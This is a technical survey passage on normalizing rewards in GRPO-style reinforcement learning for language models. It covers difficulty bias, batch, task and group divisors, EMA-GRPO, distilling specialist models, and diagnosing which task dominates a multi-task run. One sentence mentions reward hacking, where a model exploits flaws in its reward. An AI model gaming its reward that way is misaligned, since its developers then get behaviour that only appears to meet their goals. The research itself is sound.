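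Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. Each function rises whenever p rises, so for a single question the same model scores best on all of them. A model with enough capacity to answer every question correctly would also maximize them all. Davis and Recht compare the choice to that between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one varies by task. The choice matters more when a model can't learn every task fully, because the objective then influences which tasks it learns less well.

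### The difficulty-bias criticism

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "question-level difficulty bias". They note that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but that researchers usually compute the statistics over a whole batch, so all its questions have the same divisor. GRPO uses a different divisor for each question, which changes the questions' relative importance.

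They also criticize GRPO for averaging the loss over the tokens of each answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens. This weaker penalty per token can encourage the model to write longer answers when it is wrong. Among correct answers, the same averaging favours short ones.

Dr. GRPO removes both the division by σ and the division by length. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even when the reward improved more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this runaway growth and made wrong answers much shorter on five benchmarks, without reducing reasoning performance.

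Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, this experiment does not show what either one does alone. Its clearest result, shorter wrong answers, is what the length correction should produce, so it is not good evidence that the difficulty weighting does harm.

Hou separated the two changes in a later experiment. One version only replaced the division by length with division by a constant, and another, Dr. GRPO, also dropped the division by σ. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in its two runs, while standard GRPO scored 52.6% in a single run. The average scores of all four variants tested were within four percentage points of each other, and repeated runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. The experiment was too small and short to detect a modest effect of dividing by σ.

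Removing the division can also do harm when an answer's reward combines several goals. *GDPO* (2026) reports that without the division, a small model trained to use software tools never learned the required format, although its average accuracy fell by only about one point.

### Division as an adaptive step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division, arguing that it gives each prompt a suitable step size. Gradient methods can safely take larger steps where the objective has low curvature, meaning its slope changes slowly. When a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds on a prompt, small changes to the weights barely affect its success rate, and the curvature is low.

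Ge and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the curvature near the current weights is at most a constant times σ. A standard rule sets the step size to one divided by the curvature, so dividing each prompt's gradient by σ approximately follows that rule. In experiments, they found a correlation of 0.41 between a prompt's reward variance and an estimate of its curvature at the same point in training.

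Their proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt and a policy much simpler than a neural network. It also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so that an update for one prompt leaves the others unchanged. Under these conditions, the proven limit on how slowly GRPO converges is C times the limit without division, where

C = 2.5 × the average of σ over all prompts and training steps

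GRPO has the better guarantee when C is below 1, which requires an average σ below 0.4. If every prompt had a success rate of 50%, C would be 1.25. In training runs on GSM8K, C ended at 0.28 for easier problems and 0.45 for harder ones. C was below 1 from the beginning of these runs, but the methods performed alike for the first 100 steps, so a better guarantee does not ensure faster training.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with groups of eight, 500 training steps and three runs per method. All methods subtracted the group's mean and differed only in what they divided by. The table shows the final accuracy.

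| Divisor | GSM8K, easier | GSM8K, harder | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| One standard deviation for the whole batch | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Dividing by each group's standard deviation scored 2.1 to 4.2 points higher than not dividing. Ge and colleagues ran all three methods with the step size that worked best without division, so the comparison did not favour GRPO. The gap appeared between steps 100 and 300, when success rates had started to differ more between prompts. This could also explain why Hou found no clear difference after 80 steps.

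The results with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were mixed. On a training set where the model could already solve 68% of the problems, dividing by each group's standard deviation gave a final accuracy of 85.9%, dividing by the batch's gave 85.4%, and not dividing gave 86.1%. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On harder problems, GRPO finished about 6 points ahead of no division on a held-out competition test, but Ge and colleagues ran each method only once.

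They give three reasons why the easier set showed no difference. Few prompts still produced both right and wrong answers, and those that did had similar success rates. With groups of eight, division can change the relative weight of two such prompts by at most a factor of 1.5. The optimizer largely cancels any factor that all prompts share.

The step-size argument and the difficulty-bias criticism describe the same factor, 1/σ. Which description fits better depends on how the prompts interact. If their gradients are orthogonal, a larger step on a hard prompt doesn't hurt the others, and the model can reach the same result sooner. If two prompts push a shared weight in opposite directions, training settles where their weighted gradients cancel, so 1/σ affects which prompt the model does better on.

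Ge and colleagues found that gradients were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became more strongly coupled later. Their experiments, like those of Hou and of Liu and colleagues, used only mathematics problems, so they provide little evidence about conflicts between very different tasks, such as writing code and holding a conversation.

The variant IS-GRPO keeps the adaptive steps without changing the objective. It draws prompts in proportion to σ and still divides their updates by σ. A prompt with a 50% success rate has 2.3 times the σ of one with a 5% success rate, so IS-GRPO draws it 2.3 times as often, which offsets its smaller factor of 1/σ. The average update therefore points in the direction that raises the plain success rate.

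The algorithm has to estimate σ from earlier attempts at each prompt. IS-GRPO reached 87.1% on the training set, compared with 85.4% to 86.1% for the other methods. Part of this lead probably came from skipping problems that the model had already solved. In a multi-task run, the same rule would use less data from tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails, so each task's share of the data would change during training.

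## Choosing which rewards to pool when normalizing

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within one group of answers. The other main options are to divide by the spread across a whole batch or a whole task, or not to divide at all. Here, "normalization pool" means the set of rewards used to compute the spread. In the comparison below, all four options first subtract the group's mean, so an answer that beats its group's average always gets a positive advantage. The pool only affects the size of the advantages, and therefore how much influence each prompt and task has.

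### One example with four divisors

Suppose a model trains on maths and on image localization, which means drawing a box around an object. The reward for a maths answer is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for a box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. In a group of eight maths answers, four are right and four are wrong, so the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5. In a group of eight boxes, four score 0.62 and four score 0.68, so the standard deviation is 0.03.

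The batch contains equal numbers of such groups. Across each whole task, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 in maths and 0.25 in localization.

| Divisor | Value for maths | Value for localization | Maths advantages | Localization advantages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.03 | 17 to 1 |
| Batch | 0.354 | 0.354 | ±1.41 | ±0.085 | 17 to 1 |
| Task | 0.5 | 0.25 | ±1 | ±0.12 | 8 to 1 |
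| Group | 0.5 | 0.03 | ±1 | ±1 | 1 to 1 |

Batch division cannot change the balance between tasks, because it divides everything by the same number, here √((0.5² + 0.03²) / 2) ≈ 0.354. Adam largely cancels a shared factor like this, so batch division and no division should produce almost the same training.

The batch's spread depends on what the batch contains. If only a tenth of the groups are maths, the spread falls to 0.16 and the maths advantages rise to ±3.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that these statistics are noisy in small minibatches. If the training software puts each task in its own batch, dividing by the batch's spread amounts to dividing by the task's spread. A batch of localization groups, for example, has a spread of 0.03, which gives advantages of ±1.

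Some methods subtract the batch's mean instead of the group's. *REINFORCE++* (2025) describes a version with one answer per prompt, which has no group to average over. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) gives the rationale that too much optimization within a single prompt can lead to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the reward. However, a shared mean is risky in a mixture of tasks. In the example, the batch's mean is 0.575, so even the worse boxes, at 0.62, would get a positive advantage.

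### What counts as a task's spread

Task division leaves a ratio of 8 to 1 because the spread of all a task's rewards includes differences between prompts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

For localization, the variance is 0.0625 = 0.0009 + 0.0616. The second term, almost 99% of the total, comes from some images being harder than others. Subtracting the group's mean removes those differences from the advantages, but the divisor still includes them.

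*GoLongRL* avoids this by pooling only the spreads within groups:

σ_task = √(average of σ² over the task's groups)

If the two groups in the example are typical of their tasks, the divisors are 0.5 and 0.03, and both groups get advantages of ±1. Unlike group division, this method preserves differences in spread between groups from the same task, so a localization group with a spread of 0.06 gets advantages twice as large as one with a spread of 0.03.

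*GoLongRL* trains on nine long-document tasks with different reward functions, from exact matches to ranking quality. To measure balance across tasks, it computes each task's mean absolute advantage, then divides the standard deviation of these nine numbers by their mean, so 0 would mean perfect balance. The ratio was 0.54 without division, 0.34 with group division and 0.18 with task division.

Group division probably falls short partly because of silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero. If 20% of one task's groups are silent and 60% of another's, the second task has half as many groups that contribute. Silent groups also lower *GoLongRL*'s divisor for a task, which enlarges the task's other advantages. This would reduce the ratio between the two tasks' contributions from 2 to about 1.4.

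Together, task division and an extra weighting for difficulty improved balance and modestly raised the average score of a four-billion-parameter model, from 62.2 to 63.0.

Pooling only the spreads within groups is not always better. If the difference between overlaps of 0.62 and 0.68 is mostly noise, it should not count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Dividing by 0.25 keeps the overlap difference small because it is scaled against the range of quality across the task.

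### EMA-GRPO

In *OneThinker*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of task division. They trained one eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and videos, write captions, locate objects and events, track objects, and segment images (mark out an object's exact shape).

Feng and colleagues identify two imbalances. Within a task, dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards causes the difficulty bias that Liu and colleagues criticized. Without that division, there is an imbalance between tasks, because sparse rewards, such as those for maths, dominate, while dense rewards with a small range, such as those for localization, have too little effect.

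Their remedy, EMA-GRPO, keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of each task's rewards R and squared rewards:

m₁ ← 0.99 · m₁ + 0.01 · mean(R)

m₂ ← 0.99 · m₂ + 0.01 · mean(R²)

σ = √(m₂ − m₁²)

advantage = (R − group mean) / σ

The published formula for m₂ omits the square on the reward, which must be a misprint. The omission makes no difference when rewards are 0 or 1, but for localization rewards with a mean of 0.65 it would give a spread of 0.48 regardless of the true spread. If a task's mean reward exceeded 1, the formula would take the square root of a negative number.

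EMA-GRPO also limits advantages to between −5 and 5, because σ is unreliable at first. If both averages started at zero, for example, the first σ for the maths task would be about 0.07, and the limit would cut advantages of ±7.1 to ±5.

Like PopArt, EMA-GRPO tracks a running mean and mean square for each task. It has no value function to correct when these statistics change, and it uses the running mean only to compute σ, because the current group's mean serves as the baseline. It also adapts faster. Old rewards lose half their weight after 69 updates, compared with about 2,300 at the rate Hessel and colleagues used for PopArt, although PopArt updates its statistics after every rollout and EMA-GRPO after every batch.

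The two methods share a weakness. PopArt's scale includes differences between states that the value function can already predict, and EMA-GRPO's scale includes differences between prompts that the group mean removes. Both methods therefore give smaller advantages to tasks where these differences are large.

### Testing the diagnosis

Feng and colleagues compared EMA-GRPO with GRPO and Dr. GRPO on six families of tasks. All three runs started from the same model, which had already been trained on worked examples.

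| Task family | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | EMA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Locating events in time | 31.8 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Locating objects in images | 87.8 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Locating in time and space | 27.1 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking | 48.1 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Segmentation | 62.8 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

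EMA-GRPO did best in every family, beating the better of the other two methods by 1.0 to 5.2 points. But the scores do not clearly support the diagnosis. If removing the division suppressed dense rewards, Dr. GRPO should have done worse than GRPO on the last five families. It did worse on three of them, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and better on the other two, by 1.7 and 2.3 points. Its average over the five was 0.4 points higher than GRPO's, the same as its gain in question answering.

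The reward functions do not fully fit the diagnosis either. The accuracy reward for image segmentation adds three terms that can each reach 1, and the one for video segmentation adds four. Both have a wider range than the reward for a right-or-wrong question, so segmentation would not necessarily lose influence when the division is removed.

Scores are also an indirect measure of a task's influence, because training on one task can improve another. When Feng and colleagues left out the data for locating events in time, the tracking score fell from 73.0 to 67.2. A task could therefore lose influence and still improve. Measuring each task's mean absolute advantage, as *GoLongRL* did, would have tested the diagnosis more directly.

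EMA-GRPO's lead is evidence that its recipe worked well on this mixture, but not that equal influence was the reason. Its divisor includes differences between prompts, so the tasks probably still had unequal influence, as in the 8 to 1 example. A moderate imbalance may have suited these tasks. Feng and colleagues also give only one score per method and family, and don't report how much scores vary between repeated runs.

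### Pools based on difficulty

A pool can also contain prompts of similar difficulty. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization*, proposed a method called Durian that sorts each batch in two ways:

- by the visual complexity of the image, with the simplest quarter, the middle half and the most complex quarter as three pools
- by the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigns to its own answers

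Durian computes one advantage for each prompt from its complexity pool and another from its confidence pool. It adds both to the ordinary GRPO advantage in a weighted sum, which reduces the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation but doesn't eliminate it.

With right-or-wrong rewards, a pool's spread depends only on its average success rate. Suppose one of eight answers to a prompt is correct. In a pool with an average success rate of 12.5%, the spread is 0.33 and the correct answer's advantage is 2.65, as in GRPO. In a pool with an average of 50%, the advantage is 1.75. The better the sorting predicts success rates, the closer the result is to group division, but the spread is estimated from many more answers. If the sorting doesn't predict success rates, all pools have about the same spread and the method acts like batch division.

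Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.3%. Their main experiments used about 2,100 geometry problems with right-or-wrong rewards, so they do not test balance between different kinds of task. In a mixture of tasks, the sorting would have to happen within each task, because a pool containing both maths and localization prompts would give them a common divisor and preserve the ratio of 17 to 1.

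### When larger rewards carry information

*GRPO's Main Flaw* (Cesista, 2025) argues against dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation because large rewards can be informative. Suppose an agent's reward adds up the results of at least five subtasks. In one group of seven attempts, three score −1, one scores 0 and three score 1. In another, three score −5, one scores 0 and three score 5. The second group separates consistent success from consistent failure much more clearly, but the division gives both groups advantages of −1.08, 0 and 1.08.

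Cesista found that GRPO did slightly worse than methods without normalization in multi-task environments, but gives no figures. The argument against normalization is sound when all rewards share a unit, such as the number of subtasks completed. It fails when tasks use different units, because a maths reward of 1 is not 17 times as informative as a difference of 0.06 between two boxes just because the number is larger.

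Dividing by a spread computed separately for each task can keep the information without comparing units across tasks. If the two groups belong to one task, *GoLongRL*'s formula gives a spread of 3.34. The largest advantages are then ±0.30 in the first group and ±1.50 in the second, which preserves the ratio of 5 to 1.

*Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) objects that all four choices only shift and stretch rewards, so they cannot change the shape of a reward distribution, for example one with a few extreme values. It proposes replacing rewards with values based on their rank. This limits extreme values, but ranks alone cannot distinguish rewards of 0, 1 and 10 from rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

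*MedGRPO* (2025), a method for medical video, reshapes rewards before GRPO normalizes them. It passes each reward through an S-shaped curve centred on the median for its dataset and task, so median performance always earns 0.5. If GRPO then divides by the group's spread, as the standard version does, it cancels much of this adjustment. When a group's rewards fall in a narrow range, such as 0.62 to 0.68, the curve is almost a straight line there, and dividing by the spread removes its slope.

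### Comparisons at scale

In large experiments on reasoning, the choice of pool has made little difference. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on maths with group division, batch division and no division, and all three performed similarly. They chose batch division because it was marginally better, and further tests with 16,000 GPU-hours per run supported that choice. Changing one component of their recipe at a time mostly affected how efficiently the model learned, not the level it eventually reached.

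*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning models, compares the same three options and finds no significant difference between them in scores or answer length. Mistral used batch division, computing the statistics over each minibatch.

The rewards help explain these results. Khatri and colleagues used groups of 16 with right-or-wrong rewards. The spread of a group that contains both right and wrong answers then lies between 0.24 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 2.1, compared with 17 in the localization example.

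Mistral also gave maths and code the same reward scale, with 0.1 for the correct format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. It tried rewarding code for the fraction of tests passed, which mixes sparse and dense rewards. Training then discarded about a third as much data, but the score on a coding benchmark fell by 2%, so Mistral kept the all-or-nothing reward.

Khatri and colleagues also trained on maths and code together, and performance on both improved along smooth, predictable curves. But they did not compare pools on this mixture, and say that different mixtures need more study. The clearest gain from group division, which Ge and colleagues found with a smaller model, also came from maths alone. The large comparisons therefore suggest that the choice of pool matters little when tasks share one kind of reward, but they provide little evidence about mixtures like the one in *OneThinker*.

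### What developers do with mixed domains

Published reports show no standard choice. Developers who use right-or-wrong rewards often divide by the spread of rewards across the batch or don't divide at all, while those who mix different reward functions tend to adjust for each task.

| Work | Training domains | Divisor |
|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Maths and code | Minibatch |
| Khatri and colleagues | Maths, or maths and code | Batch |
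| QwenLong-L1.5, as *GoLongRL* describes it | Long documents | Task |
| *GoLongRL* | Nine long-document tasks | Task, from spreads within groups |
| Feng and colleagues | Images and video | Task, from all rewards |
| *MedGRPO* | Medical video | Group, after rescaling by dataset and task |

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of answers per prompt and uses batch division with the stated aim of stopping large groups from dominating. A common divisor cannot do this because the loss averages over answers, so a group of 16 still counts for more than a group of 4 with the same advantages.

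The reports that describe priorities between tasks usually set them through the data. *GoLongRL* samples prompts in proportion to its dataset, where exact-match questions make up 34% and summaries 0.5%. Summaries would therefore have about 0.5% of the total influence even if the advantages were perfectly balanced.

### Training specialists and merging them

Many developers in 2026 avoided part of the problem by training a separate specialist for each domain and then combining them into one model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

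*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) uses four specialists because training on all domains together has to reconcile competing updates, and training on them one after another can make the result depend on their order. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that good performance across domains was hard to achieve with mixed training, even though careful balancing was possible in principle.

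All six reports combine the specialists through on-policy distillation. A student model writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that domain computes the probability of each token. In most of these reports, training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, their natural logarithms differ by 1.10, whether the specialist originally trained on rewards of 0.01 or 1,000. *KMed-31B Technical Report* instead uses the difference between the specialist's log-probability and that of its base model, to isolate what the specialist learned in training. *Motif 3* turns off the original rewards at this stage.

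Distillation removes differences in reward scale, but tasks can still have unequal influence. *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives each domain an equal share of the prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, so a task with 10,000-token answers would supply 20 times as many terms as one with 500-token answers. Each specialist still needs its own normalization pool, which matters if its domain contains several kinds of reward.

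*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares mixed training with two ways of combining specialists. The experiments used two Qwen3 models and five domains: maths, science, code, instruction following and software tool use. In the table, "merged weights" means the original model plus 60% of each specialist's weight changes. IFBench tests instruction following and AIME is a maths competition.

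| Method | Average, 4B model | Average, 8B model | IFBench, 4B | IFBench, 8B | AIME 2026, 8B | Total GPU-hours, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.0 | 42.0 | 30.3 | 25.9 | 14.6 | none |
| Five separate specialists | 63.9 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 39.9 | 5,220 |
| Merged weights | 63.7 | 53.7 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 5,220 |
| Mixed training | 62.3 | 54.6 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 47.2 | 3,042 |
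| Distillation | 63.3 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 41.0 | 5,960 |

The three combined models have similar averages, but their results differ widely between domains. Mixed training did well in maths, where science and code data also helped. On the larger model it beat the maths specialist by 7.3 points while using a third fewer maths prompts. It did much worse on instruction following, which made up only 19% of its data and gained nothing from the other domains. Distillation kept most of each specialist's skill but did not exceed the specialists on average, and with the smaller model it used almost twice as much compute as mixed training.

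Wu, Yang and colleagues give an advantage formula that subtracts the group's mean without dividing. They did not test other pools, so normalizing differently might have reduced the loss in instruction following. They attribute the loss to instruction following's small share of the data and the lack of help from other domains, which suggests that normalization alone would not have removed it.

### A guide to choosing

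Before training, it helps to sample some answers and measure the typical spread of rewards within each task's groups, leaving out groups whose answers all received the same reward. If the largest spread is no more than about twice the smallest, the choice of pool probably matters little. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the rewards mean.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
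| All tasks use right-or-wrong rewards on the same scale | Group or batch | Group division gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts |
| Reward functions differ, and small differences within a group are meaningful | Task, from spreads within groups | It magnifies noise if the differences turn out not to be meaningful |
| Reward functions differ, and small differences within a group are partly noise | Task, from all rewards | Dense-reward tasks may have little influence |
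| All rewards share a meaningful unit, such as dollars | None or batch | Tasks with high stakes may crowd out the rest |
| Prompts have no task labels | Group, or use the reward function as the label | Group division hides how much is at stake in each prompt |
| Domains still interfere after their advantages are balanced | Separate specialists, then distillation | It costs more, and the student may not surpass its teachers |

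Normalizing rewards by task removes the scale of each task's rewards, just as normalizing by group does. To make some tasks count more than others, a designer has to weight them after normalizing or adjust the mix of training data.

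## Finding and correcting the task that dominates a run

Balanced advantages do not guarantee that every task learns. A task can still have much larger gradients than the others, or supply most of the groups that teach the model anything. Five measurements, recorded separately for each task, help to find the cause. In order, they are:

1. the length, or norm, of the task's gradient
2. the share of its groups that are silent (all answers received the same reward)
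3. its share of the batch after the training code discards silent groups
4. its gain in reward or accuracy
5. its accuracy on test questions, with the worst task's figure beside the average

Gradient norms, silent groups and batch shares measure a task's influence on the shared weights, so they can reveal a problem early in a run. Gains and test accuracy show whether the imbalance did any harm.

### Measuring a task's gradient

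The obvious method is to average the gradient over a task's samples in the batch and take the length of the result. Wu and colleagues point out that random noise makes this length too large. On average, the squared length is

|g|² + V / B

where g is the task's true gradient, B is the number of samples, and V is the variance of one sample's gradient, added up over all the weights. A language model has billions of weights, so the noise term can be larger than the quantity of interest. If two tasks have true squared norms of 1 and 4 and noise adds 10 to each, the measurements are 11 and 14. The second task's squared norm then looks only 27% larger, although it is really four times as large.

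Wu and colleagues split each task's samples into two halves, average the gradient in each half, and take the dot product of the two averages. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average and leaves |g|². A single estimate can be negative, so the estimates need smoothing. With GRPO, all answers to a prompt should go into the same half, because they share a baseline and are not independent.

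To save computation, Wu and colleagues measured only the last attention block, one of 36 in their smallest Qwen model. The first and middle blocks showed the same pattern, with more noise.

### Large gradients without larger gains

Wu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, with standard GRPO and 16 answers per prompt. They used two mixtures of tasks:

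- four domains: programming problems (Code), a number puzzle (Countdown), competition mathematics (MATH) and questions about financial reports (FinQA)
- mathematics only: two sets of hard problems (DeepScaleR and MATH) and basic sums (Arithmetic)

The tasks in each mixture were equally likely to be sampled, and every task used the same reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Differences in reward scale or in the amount of data therefore cannot explain the results.

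With Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient norm was up to 15 times larger for Code than for MATH. In the mathematics mixture, it was up to 33 times larger for Arithmetic than for the harder problems. The gradients themselves were therefore up to √15 ≈ 3.9 and √33 ≈ 5.7 times as long. In effect, Arithmetic had a learning rate up to 5.7 times that of the other tasks. The other two models showed the same pattern.

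Larger gradients might be reasonable if they led to faster learning. To check, Wu and colleagues compared average reward shortly before and after several points in training. Code had one of the lowest reward gains in its mixture despite having the largest gradients. Arithmetic gained least in the second half of training, when the model could already solve nearly all of it.

They also tried drawing more data from tasks with larger gradients. They chose task i with probability proportional to exp(|gᵢ| / η), with a minimum of 10% per task. At their main setting, η = 0.01, a task whose gradient is 0.02 longer than another's is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen, before the minimum applies. The table shows the average test accuracy for each mixture.

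| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

Sampling by gradient size lowered the average in five of the six comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 50.7% on Code but fell from 59.0% to 53.0% on Countdown and from 41.4% to 34.2% on DeepScaleR.

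Most of the differences in the averages are probably too small to interpret. In a further test with η = 0.1, the sampling probabilities were almost equal, yet the Llama model scored 2.9 points lower than with exactly equal sampling, a gap that variation between runs could explain. The experiment gives no reason to favour tasks with large gradients, but it does not prove that doing so is harmful, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that it always is.

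They looked for the cause of the imbalance in three other statistics:

- **Advantage.** Within a task, larger absolute advantages usually came with larger gradients. Across tasks, the same advantage corresponded to very different gradients, which were much larger for FinQA than for MATH.
- **Reward.** Gradients shrank as a task's reward rose, but there was no consistent relationship across tasks.
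- **Length.** FinQA had long prompts, averaging 1,162 tokens, and large gradients. But Arithmetic had the shortest prompts, at 105 tokens, and the largest gradients in its mixture. The length of the answers did not explain the gap either.

In a simple model, differences in curvature alone can produce such a gap. If a task's objective is quadratic with curvature c, the squared gradient is 2c times the improvement still available. Two tasks that could each still gain 0.1, with curvatures of 1 and 33, have squared gradients of 0.2 and 6.6. A larger gradient means more room for improvement within a single task, but a difference in gradients between tasks may only reflect their curvatures. Wu and colleagues could not identify what makes the gradients of particular tasks large.

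Equal advantages do not give equal gradients, because normalization does not control the length of ∇ log π. A check that compares only the tasks' average advantages, like the one in *GoLongRL*, can miss a large imbalance in their gradients. Wu and colleagues did not retrain with rescaled gradients, so they did not measure how much the other tasks would have gained from a correction.

### How often a group is silent

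If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers is silent with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that all answers are correct, and the second is the chance that all are wrong. For groups of eight:

| Success rate | All correct | All wrong | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.98 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 85.1% |

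Larger groups are more likely to provide a learning signal, but they take more compute. At a success rate of 0.02, every answer still fails in 72% of groups of 16 and 27% of groups of 64.

A task's average success rate is not enough to calculate its silent share. If the model always solves half of a task's prompts and never solves the other half, the average is 50% but every group is silent. Counting the silent groups directly is safer.

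Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of the Big-Math prompts would be silent with groups of eight, and 17% would still be silent with groups of 64. In their simulated training run, the silent share rose as the policies mastered more prompts. An easy task can therefore lose influence during training even if the data stays the same.

Groups whose answers are all correct need to be counted separately from groups whose answers are all wrong, because the remedies differ. If all the answers are wrong, easier prompts or larger groups can help. If they are all correct, the task may need harder prompts or less data.

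Another option for all-correct groups is to add wrong answers deliberately. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two small Qwen3 models only on mathematics problems that the original model had solved eight times out of eight. In each group, they replaced two of the eight answers with wrong ones, generated by asking the model for an incorrect solution. If the other six answers are correct, each gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The average score on eight benchmarks was 31.5 for the smaller model and 41.2 for the larger one, compared with 28.9 and 38.7 with ordinary GRPO.

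Yang and colleagues also tried adding imaginary rewards of 0 when computing the mean and standard deviation, which gives every correct answer a positive advantage. With the larger model, this did worse than ordinary GRPO, scoring 32.9 or 35.9 depending on how many zeros they added, so non-zero advantages were not enough on their own. They did not test either method on a mixture of tasks where one could dominate training.

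Small rewards for format can hide groups that give no signal about correctness. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, but seven earn 0.1 for the right format and one earns 0. After division by the standard deviation, the badly formatted answer has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38. The group doesn't count as silent, but it trains the model only on format. Counting the groups that contain both correct and wrong answers avoids this problem.

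### How filtering changes the mixture

DAPO samples more prompts than it needs, discards groups whose responses all get the same reward, and fills the batch with the rest. This avoids wasting places in the batch on groups that give no gradient, but it can change the mix of tasks because some tasks lose more groups than others.

For example, suppose an engineer draws equal numbers of mathematics and logic prompts, and 10% of the mathematics groups and 70% of the logic groups are silent. Filtering out the silent groups leaves mathematics and logic in a ratio of 3 to 1. A filtered batch of 128 groups then contains about 96 from mathematics and 32 from logic, a 75:25 split instead of the intended 50:50.

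Turning off the filter does not restore the balance, because the groups it would have removed stay in the batch with advantages of zero, and the groups that affect the weights are still in the ratio 3 to 1. To get 64 useful groups from each task, the engineer has to generate about 71 groups for mathematics and 213 for logic. The total of 284 is a third more than the 213 that DAPO needs to fill the batch regardless of task.

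### Checking what each task gained

A small gain on a task can mean that other tasks are crowding it out, or that the model could already do it. Training a separate model on that task alone helps distinguish the two. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on different mixtures of mathematics and chat. Even with 90% mathematics, the mixed model did worse at mathematics than one trained only on mathematics.

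An uneven mixture is not always harmful. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training on about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. It reports no decline on its benchmarks and higher scores for knowledge, tool use and instruction following.

Average accuracy can hide a failed task. Scores of 90%, 60% and 15% have the same average as scores of 60%, 55% and 50%, but the worst-task accuracy is 15% in the first set and 50% in the second. Some researchers also report the average relative change, which gives more weight to weak tasks. A gain of 5 points is a 50% relative gain for a task that started at 10%, but only about 6% for one that started at 80%.

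The next table shows how the measurements relate in an invented run with equal sampling. The gradient lengths cover only the groups left after filtering, so silent groups do not count twice.

| | Arithmetic | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gradient length | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Silent groups | 80%, nearly all correct | 10% | 70%, nearly all wrong |
| Share of the filtered batch | 14% | 64% | 21% |
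| Approximate share of the update | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Accuracy before and after | 95% to 96% | 30% to 41% | 12% to 13% |

Each task's share of the update is its share of the batch multiplied by its gradient length, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. This is approximate because the tasks' gradients can point in different directions. Arithmetic has few groups left in the batch and little left to learn, but it still supplies 40% of the update, so the run would lose little if its weight were reduced. Logic has too little influence, but most of its groups give no learning signal because the puzzles are too hard, so easier puzzles may help more than a larger weight. Code has the largest share, but it is also the only task that clearly improved.

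### Adjusting the mixture for the worst task

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) automates two of these corrections. Its method, MT-GRPO, gives more weight to tasks that do badly or improve slowly, and keeps groups that provide no learning signal from distorting the resulting task mixture.

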